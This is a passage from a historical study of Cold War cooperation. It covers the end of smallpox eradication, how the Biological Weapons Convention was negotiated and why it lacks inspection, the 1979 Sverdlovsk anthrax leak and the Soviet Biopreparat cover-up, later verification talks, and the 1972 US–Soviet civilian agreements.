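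Henderson settled the details in private. He went to Moscow in July 1967, and he worked with Venediktov on quality controls and on choosing Soviet staff for the programme. In a confidential memo of October 1968, two months after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, he told WHO colleagues that problems with the Soviets should "not be openly discussed" and called relations "most satisfactory". He also took care to credit the Soviet Union with starting the programme. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples from the field.

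Henderson remembered only one real failure of cooperation. Near the end of the campaign, staff had encouraged one another with a passage from a novel by Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident, about the "final inch" of a task. Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author of the final report, insisted on leaving the passage out. Manela found a more fragile relationship in the archives, and thinks Henderson made the cooperation sound smoother than it was.

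### Who eradicated smallpox?

CSIS and Brookings studied the campaign for lessons about cooperation between the United States and China. They say the campaign succeeded because the WHO brought the Cold War rivals together, eradication served each country's own interests, and health experts could work without much political interference.

Manela agrees that the WHO was important, and adds that neither superpower would have let the other take credit for eradicating smallpox, but both could let the WHO take it. The worst quarrel between the two sides in the polio trials had been over credit. A neutral host could reduce that problem.

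The WHO's own officials were often less helpful. Many staff in its regional offices preferred to build basic health services and saw the smallpox campaign as a distraction. In 1970 the regional office for the Americas had more smallpox money than it could use, but the WHO left it there while Asia and Africa were short of funds. Manela therefore values the WHO more as a setting for cooperation than as an organisation.

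National interest explains less than CSIS suggests. The United States was already paying to keep smallpox out in 1958, but for years it did little to support the Soviet proposal for eradication. It acted on its interest in eradication only after the malaria campaign faltered and Johnson needed a popular international cause. Competition for influence in the Third World helped at that stage.

The experts also had freedom partly because leaders in Moscow and Washington paid the programme little attention after approving it. Manela points out that smallpox eradication was a poor tool for putting pressure on Third World governments, unlike the food aid that Johnson had tried to use against India, which made it unattractive to tie the programme to other political demands. When David Sencer, the CDC's director, moved staff and money into Bangladesh, hardly anyone in Washington asked why.

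In *Re-assessing the Foundations*, Bhattacharya and Campani (2019) object to putting the superpowers at the centre. They argue that histories by American participants, and the official history that Henderson co-wrote, undervalue the work done before 1967. The WHO's regional office for the Americas called for eradication in 1950, and Peru was free of endemic smallpox by 1955 and Venezuela by 1956. India tested its methods in one district of each state before starting a national campaign in 1962. Burma was free of the disease by 1966. Endemic countries also bargained over the terms of their participation. In 1967, for example, Argentina insisted on using its own cheaper liquid vaccine.

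Some evidence also suggests that the United States was not wholly indifferent to smallpox. In 1963 an American delegate proposed spending $10 million from the WHO's regular budget on fighting the disease. Several African delegates supported him, but the proposal failed.

Bhattacharya and Campani are convincing about who did the work, but their case for a worldwide decline before 1967 is weaker. The WHO recorded 93,132 cases in 1959, 122,927 in 1963 and 67,784 in 1966. The fall was uneven, and if there were really at least 10 million cases a year, governments were reporting fewer than one in a hundred. A change in reporting could easily look like a change in disease. The successes of particular countries are better evidence. They showed that eradication was possible, and the extra money, better vaccine and containment after 1967 made it much faster.

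Henderson gave the endemic countries most of the credit. He told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2008) that his staff were mainly catalysts and that "it was the countries themselves that actually did the job". The superpowers supplied most of the donated vaccine and much of the money, but they did not have to work closely together. Each could send its contribution to the WHO or to a third country, so they needed fairly little trust in each other.

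### After the last case

Ethiopia contained its last outbreak in August 1976, but by then war and refugees had spread the virus to Somalia, where the last natural case occurred on 26 October 1977.

Countries would stop vaccinating only if they believed smallpox was gone everywhere, and governments sometimes concealed cases. The WHO therefore sent international commissions to formerly endemic countries at least two years after their last known case. In 1974 Indonesia told its commission that it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries gave their commissions the same freedom. Verification was unusually easy to accept because inspectors were looking for a visible rash and a country with nothing to hide gained from letting them look.

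Fenner's *Smallpox and its eradication* (1988) reproduces the certificate of eradication, which is dated 9 December 1979. The World Health Assembly declared eradication on 8 May 1980, according to Science First Hand's *Smallpox under control*. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came between those dates, too late to show whether the field campaign could have survived the end of détente. Throughout these years, the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

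The United States and Russia still keep stocks of the smallpox virus, in Atlanta and in Siberia. *From Russia without love* sets out the case for destroying them: most people are now susceptible to a disease that would kill a third of those infected, and making the vaccine does not require the smallpox virus. Some virologists want to keep the stocks for research on better vaccines and antiviral drugs, and Sandakhchiev opposed their destruction in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*. Mutual suspicion makes the decision harder, because inspectors can confirm that a village has no smallpox far more easily than they can confirm that a country has no hidden vials of the virus.

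The WHO can no longer host cooperation between the United States and China as it did between the Cold War superpowers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government accused it of being too "China-centric" and temporarily stopped funding it. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. China remains a member. The Soviet bloc had also walked out of the WHO earlier, during the Cold War, partly in protest against American influence, and Zhdanov could make his proposal only after the bloc returned.

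## How the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed

On 10 April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the possession of weapons that spread disease. The polio and smallpox campaigns had not required either superpower to give up any military strength. But the convention dealt with weapons, and it gave each side almost no way to check that the other was complying.

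### The gap in the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. It also banned germ warfare, at Poland's suggestion (Rissanen, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). Gas had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War. German agents had also infected Allied livestock with anthrax, but to little effect. Most countries came out of the war thinking biological weapons were fairly useless, according to Lele (2025) in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

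The Protocol did not ban developing, making or storing either kind of weapon. Some states also declared on joining that it would no longer bind them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke it. For those states it was only a promise not to use the weapons first, which left them a reason to keep a stock for retaliation. Japan signed the Protocol but had set up a biological weapons unit in Manchuria by 1932, and later used biological weapons against China. During the Second World War, Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union also had biological weapons programmes.

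### Britain's proposal and the Soviet objections

Diplomats had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. On 10 July 1969 it submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva that the Americans and Soviets chaired jointly. James Leonard, who led the American delegation, recalled that most of the other delegations received the draft coldly.

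The Soviet Union and its allies answered in September with a draft covering both biological and chemical weapons. They argued that the Geneva Protocol and UN resolutions had treated the two together, and that banning only one might speed up the arms race in the other. Many non-aligned countries agreed. They thought chemical weapons were the more pressing problem and feared that banning only biological weapons would imply that chemical ones were acceptable.

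*Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a set of talking points for a scientist who was to support the US position, contains the American answers. Germs multiply, unlike gas, and can spread back to the side that released them. Gas takes effect at once, which makes it useful in battle, but an army would need enormous quantities to cover the area that a biological attack could reach. Since the two weapons serve different purposes, a country that gave up one would gain little by building more of the other.

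The U.S. Department of State's history of the talks, published with the convention's text, also records a practical argument for banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Many countries kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack, and would not give them up unless they could be sure that others had too. Tying the two bans together would therefore have delayed the easier biological ban until the chemical one was agreed.

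### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

In 1969 the American programme was in political trouble. An accident during nerve gas testing in Utah had alarmed the public, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing complaints at the United Nations. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut $16 million of research funding. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, expected more criticism and in April asked for a review. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was also sending Kissinger, a former colleague, studies of the weapons' risks and limitations (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*).

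The staff of the National Security Council summarised the case against biological weapons in October 1969. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects well or confine them to the target. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would already have done the killing. Biological weapons were also a poor means of retaliation, because detecting the attack, delivering the reply and waiting for the enemy's population to fall ill would all take time. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

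The review offered four choices:

1. keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons
2. keep only the incapacitating ones, which make people ill without usually killing them
3. do research for both attack and defence
4. do research for defence alone

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the fourth choice. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the arguments for keeping the weapons: they might deter a biological attack, incapacitating agents could help before an amphibious landing, and rebuilding production from scratch would take two or three years. Kissinger's *Talking Points* for the October meeting suggested a smaller loss, since the United States could "move quickly" to make the agents again if the existing factory stayed in readiness. Only the fourth choice would leave Nixon free to support the British draft.

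On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, lethal or not, and ordered plans for disposing of the stocks. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) committed the United States to the "principles and objectives" of the British draft, though not yet to its wording. The memorandum also ended the government's use of the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". The government would now have a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme.

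The announcement left out toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but which do not multiply or spread from person to person. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, and officials disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. On 14 February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins as well.

The considerations were political as well as military. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, advised him to publicize any renunciation widely, to overcome public cynicism about earlier policy. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Wright, in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (1990), sees the decision partly as a compromise in which Nixon answered critics by giving up the weapons the armed forces valued least, but kept the tear gas and herbicides that US forces were using in Vietnam.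 She also thinks the precise reasons for the decision remain unclear.

Wright suggests that another motive may have been decisive. An observer of American policy had argued in 1964 that cheap weapons of mass destruction would help dozens of weaker countries more than the great powers, so the great powers gained by keeping war expensive. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, made much the same argument at the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969. If biological weapons spread, both superpowers would lose some of the advantage their costly arsenals gave them over other countries. On this view, the superpowers were protecting that shared advantage, and a ban could benefit both without either gaining on the other.

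The declassified record only partly supports this motive. The National Security Council staff noted in October 1969 that the weapons were cheap and that virtually any industrial nation could make them, but they did not list this as a reason for giving them up. *Possible Comments on BW* does make the argument, but in order to persuade other countries. The surviving papers give much more space to the weapons' poor military value and the political disadvantages of keeping them.

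### How useless were they?

Officials who want to drop a programme have a reason to play down what it can do. According to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme reached fruition after 25 years of effort, just when Nixon ended it. Wright also writes that the expansion of the 1950s and 1960s produced systems that could spread lethal agents over vast areas.

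The armed forces had tested the weapons extensively in the 1960s, partly at sea. The main report that the National Security Council received in November 1969 lists uncertain control over the affected area as a reason against keeping lethal agents. According to a footnote, however, control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack, "based on results of testing to date", although the agents needed large safety zones. The general description of the weapons as unreliable was therefore too sweeping.

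In 1964 General J. H. Rothschild, a retired head of the American programme, claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a conventional attack on Western Europe. He was hardly impartial, and no trial could have shown what the spraying would do across a continent.

The stronger reasons for renouncing biological weapons applied even if the weapons worked. An infection takes days to make soldiers ill, and a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from being able to infect them too. Both reasons are much weaker for a state without nuclear weapons. The National Security Council staff came close to admitting this when they conceded that incapacitating agents might be useful against an unprepared "third world" enemy that could not escalate.

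American diplomats were soon arguing the opposite abroad. When non-aligned governments objected that biological weapons were no serious military threat, *Possible Comments on BW* suggested replying that a state could use some of them for sabotage or a massive first strike. The two positions are compatible if the weapons were much less useful to the United States than to others.

Even governments with nuclear weapons could disagree about how useful biological weapons were. The Soviet Union also had a nuclear arsenal, yet it secretly expanded its biological programme after signing the convention. Mauroni rejects the argument that nuclear weapons made chemical and biological weapons redundant, because these gave leaders an option between conventional and nuclear war. That reasoning is more persuasive for chemical weapons, which act fast enough to affect a battle.

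### The Soviet reversal

Other governments welcomed Nixon's announcement, and Britain, Canada and Sweden declared that they had no biological weapons and would not make any. But the talks stayed deadlocked throughout 1970. As late as 20 February 1971, the Washington Post ran a headline about the Soviets pressing for a ban on both gas and germs (listed in CBW Events, *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*).

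On 30 March the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a new draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. A week later a correspondent at the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) wrote to Meselson that the Eastern countries had accepted the American and British view.

The Soviet government's reasons for doing so are less clear than Nixon's. Wright thinks the American renunciation may have convinced Moscow that Washington was willing to negotiate. That is plausible, but the renunciation had come sixteen months earlier, so it can't explain the timing by itself. Suresh (2025) argues in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* that the Soviet government came to support the ban as part of its diplomatic strategy, without intending to comply. Because the treaty had no inspections, a government that didn't intend to comply would have had little to fear from it.

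The remaining negotiations went quickly. The Geneva committee had grown to 26 members by then, but the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the American documents describes such talks as "fundamentally U.S.-Soviet dialogues". The American and Soviet delegations worked out a common text and submitted it on 5 August 1971 as separate but identical drafts. The final version, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons* (1971), had twelve sponsors from both blocs, including Poland, Hungary, Canada and Italy. The General Assembly endorsed it on 16 December by 110 votes to 0.

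France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and then passed its own law banning biological weapons. China took no part in the negotiations and called the convention a "sham", objecting that it did not cover chemical weapons. Both countries had joined by 1986.

The convention could not take effect until 22 governments had ratified it, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The US Senate delayed for more than two years because it first wanted to settle whether the Geneva Protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides used in Vietnam. It approved the Protocol and the convention together in December 1974. The convention came into force on 26 March 1975, and by May 2025 it had 189 member states.

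### What the convention requires

In Article I, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban extends to weapons and equipment for delivering them. The article names no particular germs, so it also covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. Whether a stock of anthrax is legal depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a small amount to test a vaccine, but a tonne would be very hard to justify.

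The convention does not list research among the activities it forbids. Nixon's memorandum allowed the United States to study the offensive aspects of biological agents as far as its defences required. Wright points out that whether research was allowed therefore depended on the researchers' motive, even though the same experiment can serve attack or defence. Wampler reports that this ambiguity helped persuade the Soviets that the Americans had never really stopped their offensive work.

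Under Article II, members had to destroy their weapons, or convert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the convention's entry into force. American departments and agencies certified that they had complied by the deadline, 26 December 1975. But earlier that year, a Senate inquiry had found that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins, which violated Nixon's order. According to Wampler, the stock included 100 grams of anthrax.

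Article V obliges members to consult one another about any problem. Cuba used it in 1997, alleging that an American crop-spraying plane had released an insect pest over the island. Both governments presented evidence at a meeting of members. Of the twelve countries that gave an opinion, nine thought the evidence did not support the allegation, and China and Vietnam thought it impossible to say. The procedure at least allowed members to hear the accusation, but the convention had no investigators to send to Cuba.

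Article VI lets a member that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, and members must cooperate if it does. But the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto the Council's decisions, so the countries best able to run a large secret programme could also block an investigation of it. Rissanen found that no member had lodged a complaint by the end of 2002, despite many accusations, and thinks governments held back because a formal charge would be so political.

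Article X gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This right is the convention's positive incentive, and developing countries have pressed hard for more exchange. It is in tension with Article III, which forbids helping anyone to make biological weapons, because much of what members might exchange could also be used to make them.

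### Why there is no inspection

Cold War mistrust, the usual explanation for the convention's lack of inspections, is only part of the reason. Suresh rightly notes that the Soviets feared American spies posing as inspectors, that the Americans doubted inspectors would find a hidden Soviet programme, and that non-aligned countries asked for strict verification without getting it. But the proposal already lacked inspections before the Soviets had agreed to discuss it. Kissinger told Nixon in November 1969 that the British draft had no on-site verification and relied on agencies under UN auspices to investigate alleged breaches.

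Inspection would also have been unusually difficult. A biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine plant, whereas a missile silo is large and has only one use. Under Article I, whether work is allowed depends on its purpose, which an inspector cannot see. Stocks are also a poor guide, because the agents decay and a state planning to use them needs the ability to make more. The National Security Council staff had called the biological threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable".

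The most important reason is probably that the Americans did not think they needed inspection. They had already given up the weapons without asking for anything in return, so the treaty did not take away any weapon they still wanted. If the Soviets cheated, the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent. Mearsheimer warns that a state that cheats on a military agreement may win before the victim can respond, but American officials did not believe that biological weapons could bring such a victory. In Grieco's terms, they saw little military value in whatever the Soviets might gain by cheating.

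That reasoning made the treaty possible but also left it weak. The reasoning covers only the danger that one government would defeat another with these weapons, not the danger of an accident at a secret plant or of materials and skills spreading to other countries.

### Why chemical weapons had to wait

Armies had used gas on a huge scale and still planned for its use. In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and American officials generally agreed that the Soviet Union was better prepared for chemical war in Europe. Nerve gas kills quickly enough to affect a battle, and soldiers facing it must wear masks and heavy protective clothing that slow them down. If only one side can use gas, only the other side is slowed, so generals wanted to be able to reply in kind. The National Security Council staff recorded an opposing view, that nuclear weapons were enough to deter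 a chemical attack, but Nixon kept the stockpile and renounced only its first use.

Cheating on a chemical ban could therefore bring a real military advantage, and neither side would sign one without a way to check compliance. Article IX of the convention committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Senator Edmund Muskie drew attention to this promise in *Ban on Biological Weapons* (1971), his statement to the Senate the day after the superpowers submitted their common draft.

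The superpowers began bilateral talks on banning chemical weapons in August 1976. By August 1979, according to Wright, they broadly agreed on which chemicals to cover and how to verify the ban, including some on-site inspection, but détente collapsed within months. The United States made no chemical weapons between 1969 and December 1987, so the Soviet warning that a separate biological treaty would speed up the chemical arms race proved wrong on the American side.

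Governments agreed on a chemical weapons treaty only after Gorbachev's government had accepted intrusive inspections in the late 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they signed in January 1993, gave a permanent body of inspectors the right to enter chemical plants.

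## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the secret Soviet weapons programme

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. The wind carried them south over houses and factories, and at least 66 people died in the following weeks. The Soviet Union had been bound by the Biological Weapons Convention for four years, and its officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

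Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of grazing animals. People can catch it by touching sick animals, eating infected meat or breathing in the spores, but they do not normally pass it to one another. Farming regions occasionally see cases from touching animals or eating meat, but an outbreak in which dozens of people inhale spores in the middle of a city is much harder to explain without a laboratory.

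### The tainted-meat story

Doctors in Sverdlovsk confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Health teams handed out antibiotics and disinfected homes, fire brigades washed walls and trees, and police shot stray dogs. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and guards at road checkpoints burned meat arriving from the south. The authorities offered vaccination to 59,000 people, and about 80% of them received at least one dose. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

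Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. That March, while the convention's members were holding their first review conference in Geneva, the US government asked Moscow for an explanation and made its suspicions public. Soviet journals then described an outbreak among livestock that had spread to people through meat. Time's *New report on germ research* put the deaths in the hundreds and noted that the symptoms looked more like anthrax of the lungs than of the gut. The quarrel lasted through the 1980s and, according to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), ended only when the Soviet Union did. The United States never took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

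Some Western scientists found the Soviet account believable, including Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger against biological weapons. In 1986 he renewed his requests to investigate, and two years later two of the Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States to present their evidence. They described 96 cases: 79 of intestinal anthrax, 64 of them fatal, and 17 of skin infection, none of them fatal. Meselson and three colleagues who attended thought the doctors had made a plausible case but wanted more autopsy evidence and more information about where the patients had been.

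They had some reason to think so. Anthrax had circulated among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution, livestock south of the city had died of it that spring, and the doctors gave detailed figures, including a nearly correct count of the dead. Most of the deception concerned the cause, which outsiders could not check without visiting the city.

### Where the victims were on 2 April

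Meselson's team finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The records had been confiscated, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other evidence (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, led interviews with relatives and survivors. They compiled a table of 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

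Most of the patients lived and worked in the south of the city. Nine of the patients whose addresses the team knew neither lived nor worked there, and these nine were the most useful. Five of them had attended classes for military reservists at an army base in the affected area. One man's diary confirmed that the classes began on the morning of 2 April. The reservists went home each evening, so they probably inhaled the spores in the daytime that week.

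The team next mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days that week, placing most workers at their workplaces and pensioners at home. The map put 57 of the patients in a strip about 4 km long that ran from the military microbiology facility, known as Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km from the compound.

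Weather records from the city's airport point to 2 April as the date of the release. That was the only day when the wind blew along the strip while the reservists were there and before the first patient fell ill on 4 April. It blew in that direction from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed a wind from that direction. It is hard to see why cases caused by infected meat would have lined up with the wind rather than with the shops and kitchens the meat passed through.

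One Russian objection was that a leak at Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close by than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. In the model, the dose at the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km from the source. But the cloud also widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of four. The team could not explain why none of the patients was younger than 24.

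Evidence from the autopsies supported the same conclusion. Russian pathologists had kept tissue from the bodies, and Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, reported their finding that the victims had inhaled the spores. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered the bacterium's genome from the preserved tissue of two victims. They compared it with 193 other anthrax genomes and found an ordinary Russian strain, closely related to one used in vaccines, with no sign of genetic engineering or antibiotic resistance.

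Neither the map nor the genome could show what the compound was for. Either a vaccine laboratory or a weapons plant could use a natural strain. The compound's officials told Russian newspapers in the early 1990s that they had been improving a vaccine and knew of no leak. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, and ended their paper by saying that the compound's activities and the cause of the release were still unknown.

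Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official of the weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that the outbreak happened because workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He said hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown the other way. That estimate seems far too high. At the ceramics factory in the path of the cloud, 1% to 2% of the workers fell ill, and even 2% of the whole city would have been 24,000 people.

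### Biopreparat and the defectors

Compound 19 belonged to the Ministry of Defence. The larger secret was Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the Soviet government built up from the mid-1970s, soon after signing the convention. Its institutes and factories did some real work on vaccines and medicines, which made the cover story hard to disprove. Alibekov, who became its first deputy chief, later estimated that it had employed tens of thousands of people.

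In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and gave Western governments their first detailed inside account of it. The United States and Britain presented their concerns in Moscow on 14 May 1990, and President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Camp David a few weeks later. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) introduces internal Soviet papers from these months. They show the top leadership debating how to maintain the cover-up while rejecting the Western protests, so by then the armed forces can't have been solely responsible for the deception.

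Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, suggest that the two governments avoided the convention's procedures because these would have meant sharing secret intelligence with too many countries. The governments probably had a diplomatic reason as well. In 1990 they needed Gorbachev's agreement on German unification and nuclear arms, and a public accusation could have lost them his agreement on both. They kept the issue separate from their other dealings with him, in this case to protect those negotiations.

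Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In April 1992 he renounced the programme, and in May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. But the head of the committee Yeltsin had set up to oversee chemical and biological disarmament soon said he doubted that the infection came from the military site.

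### Inspections that stopped at the military gates

American and British experts first visited Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They saw equipment that was hard to reconcile with purely civilian work, though their hosts offered innocent explanations for most of it. At an institute in Siberia, a researcher told David Kelly, a British inspector, that the staff were working with smallpox virus, but senior staff denied it.

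Alibekov was part of a Soviet team that toured American sites that December. He later said he had expected to find a weapons programme but found abandoned buildings. He left for the United States in 1992 and told American officials what he knew.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a longer series of visits, starting with non-military sites. Russia insisted on equal rights, so its inspectors went to commercial drug plants in the West. Military laboratories were to come next, but the Russian armed forces would not open theirs on terms that the other two governments accepted. The process gradually ended in the mid-1990s, and Compound 19 remained closed to Western inspectors.

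The inspectors made their visits under better conditions than most inspectors can hope for. A defector who knew the buildings helped them, and the Russian president had publicly renounced the programme. They still depended on the consent of officials who had spent their careers hiding the programme.

### Why sign and then cheat?

The lack of inspections made cheating easy, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet government wanted to cheat. Britain and the United States could have cheated just as easily, but they gave up their weapons.

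One motive was the belief, held by many Soviet officials, that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The CIA's hidden stock can only have strengthened their suspicion. Alibekov's surprise in 1991 suggests that at least some of the people doing the work sincerely believed this. But the belief would also have been convenient, since their jobs depended on an American threat.

Scientists had their own interests too. Soviet genetics had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the subject altogether and had Stalin's backing. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the leadership to catch up in molecular biology, citing its military uses as a reason to fund it. Once Biopreparat existed, its managers and the generals had budgets to defend, and secrecy shielded them from critics.

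Disbelief probably explains why the Soviet Union kept a programme better than it explains why the programme grew so large. A government that only feared an American attack could have spent its money on vaccines and detectors, and it already had nuclear weapons for retaliation. Institutional interests fit the growth better. How much each motive mattered is still uncertain, because the original decisions are much less well documented than the cover-up.

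American officials expected in 1969 that the Soviet Union would gain little military advantage by cheating, and nothing revealed later shows they were wrong. The programme never altered the nuclear balance, and the people it killed in 1979 were Soviet citizens.

### Did the treaty still do good?

Two members are known to have run weapons programmes in breach of the convention. South Africa ratified it in 1975 and in 1981 began Project Coast, which supplied poisons and germs for assassinations. Its defence scientists had earlier judged biological weapons useless in a hot, dry country, but the government changed its mind when it wanted ways to kill opponents quietly. After American and British pressure, Nelson Mandela's government disclosed the programme to the convention's members.

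Other countries did not rush to follow. Cross and Klotz cite a survey by Seth Carus, who found 15 countries with known programmes between 1915 and 2015 and another eight with probable or possible ones. Most were small and lasted only a few years. Cross and Klotz credit the convention with strengthening a nearly universal norm against biological weapons, but they also argue that governments gave them up because they had little military use. If so, many governments would have given them up without a treaty.

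The convention's clearest benefit came in 1990, when it allowed Britain and the United States to accuse Moscow of breaking a promise. It also gave Yeltsin an existing commitment to return to when he later renounced the programme. But the accusation depended on a defector, and the convention itself had produced no evidence in the eleven years since Sverdlovsk.

### Verification since the Cold War

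In 1994 the members agreed to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The draft required governments to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to some of them, and it let one member request an investigation of another member. The Chemical Weapons Convention was the obvious model. Negotiators came to describe the aim as transparency, because visits could make a secret programme harder to run but could not prove that none existed.

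In 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, saying that it would not help anyone verify compliance and would put security and commercial secrets at risk. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few governments had expected the United States to also reject the whole negotiating format. The technical objection was serious, as the visits to Russia had shown. But Donald Mahley, the ambassador who delivered the rejection, later admitted that the United States had criticised other countries' ideas without doing the work to propose better ones. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote him at length and conclude that two decades were wasted. Dando and Whitby had worked on a project supporting the protocol, so they are not neutral, but Mahley's account supports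 them.

Talks on verification resumed only after 2022, when the Americans said they were willing to explore it and the members set up a working group. On 23 September 2025 President Trump went further and told the United Nations that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, found no further action by December and no expert who thought AI could close the gap in verification alone. AI might help search public information for signs of a hidden programme, but it does not give inspectors access to closed sites.

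The working group decides by consensus, so any member can block it. In February 2026 members disagreed over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding or some could be voluntary, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of the August session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Export controls were another obstacle. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), importing countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse.

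The talks are further from establishing inspections than one might infer from the 93.5% figure. Members may withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and the verification text mostly sets the agenda for a further working group. When the last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, delegates had five days to finish. *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told them by video that AI could greatly increase the danger from biological weapons. Even if members agree on every paragraph and a review conference adopts the report in 2027, the convention will have no inspectors.

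## The 1972 US–Soviet agreements and their use as sanctions

At the Moscow summit of May 1972, six weeks after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States and the Soviet Union signed four agreements on civilian cooperation, covering the environment, health, space, and science and technology. By 1974 they had added seven more, on agriculture, the oceans, transport, atomic energy, other energy research, housing and the artificial heart. Political leaders had paid little attention to the smallpox programme after approving it, but these agreements were their own project, and from 1980 American presidents cut them back to punish the Soviet Union.

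### Committees, working groups and travel bills

The two countries had exchanged scientists since 1958, under an agreement that limited the number and length of most visits. Those exchanges mainly let scientists get to know one another, while the 1972 agreements were meant to have them work together on particular problems. Nixon told Congress on 1 June 1972 that the new agreements would also give both countries a "steadily growing vested interest" in good relations. According to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), Kissinger made the eleven agreements a centrepiece of his effort to improve relations with Moscow.

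The environment and the science and technology agreements worked in much the same way. In each, a joint committee of officials chose topics, and working groups of specialists from both countries turned them into projects. Under the environmental agreement, whose text is in EPA's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty*, the committee would normally meet once a year, in Washington and Moscow. It started with 30 topics in 11 areas, from air pollution to earthquake prediction, and within about a year its working groups were discussing 109. The science and technology commission had approved 44 projects by the end of 1973. Its rules required the benefits to balance over the agreement as a whole, but not in every project.

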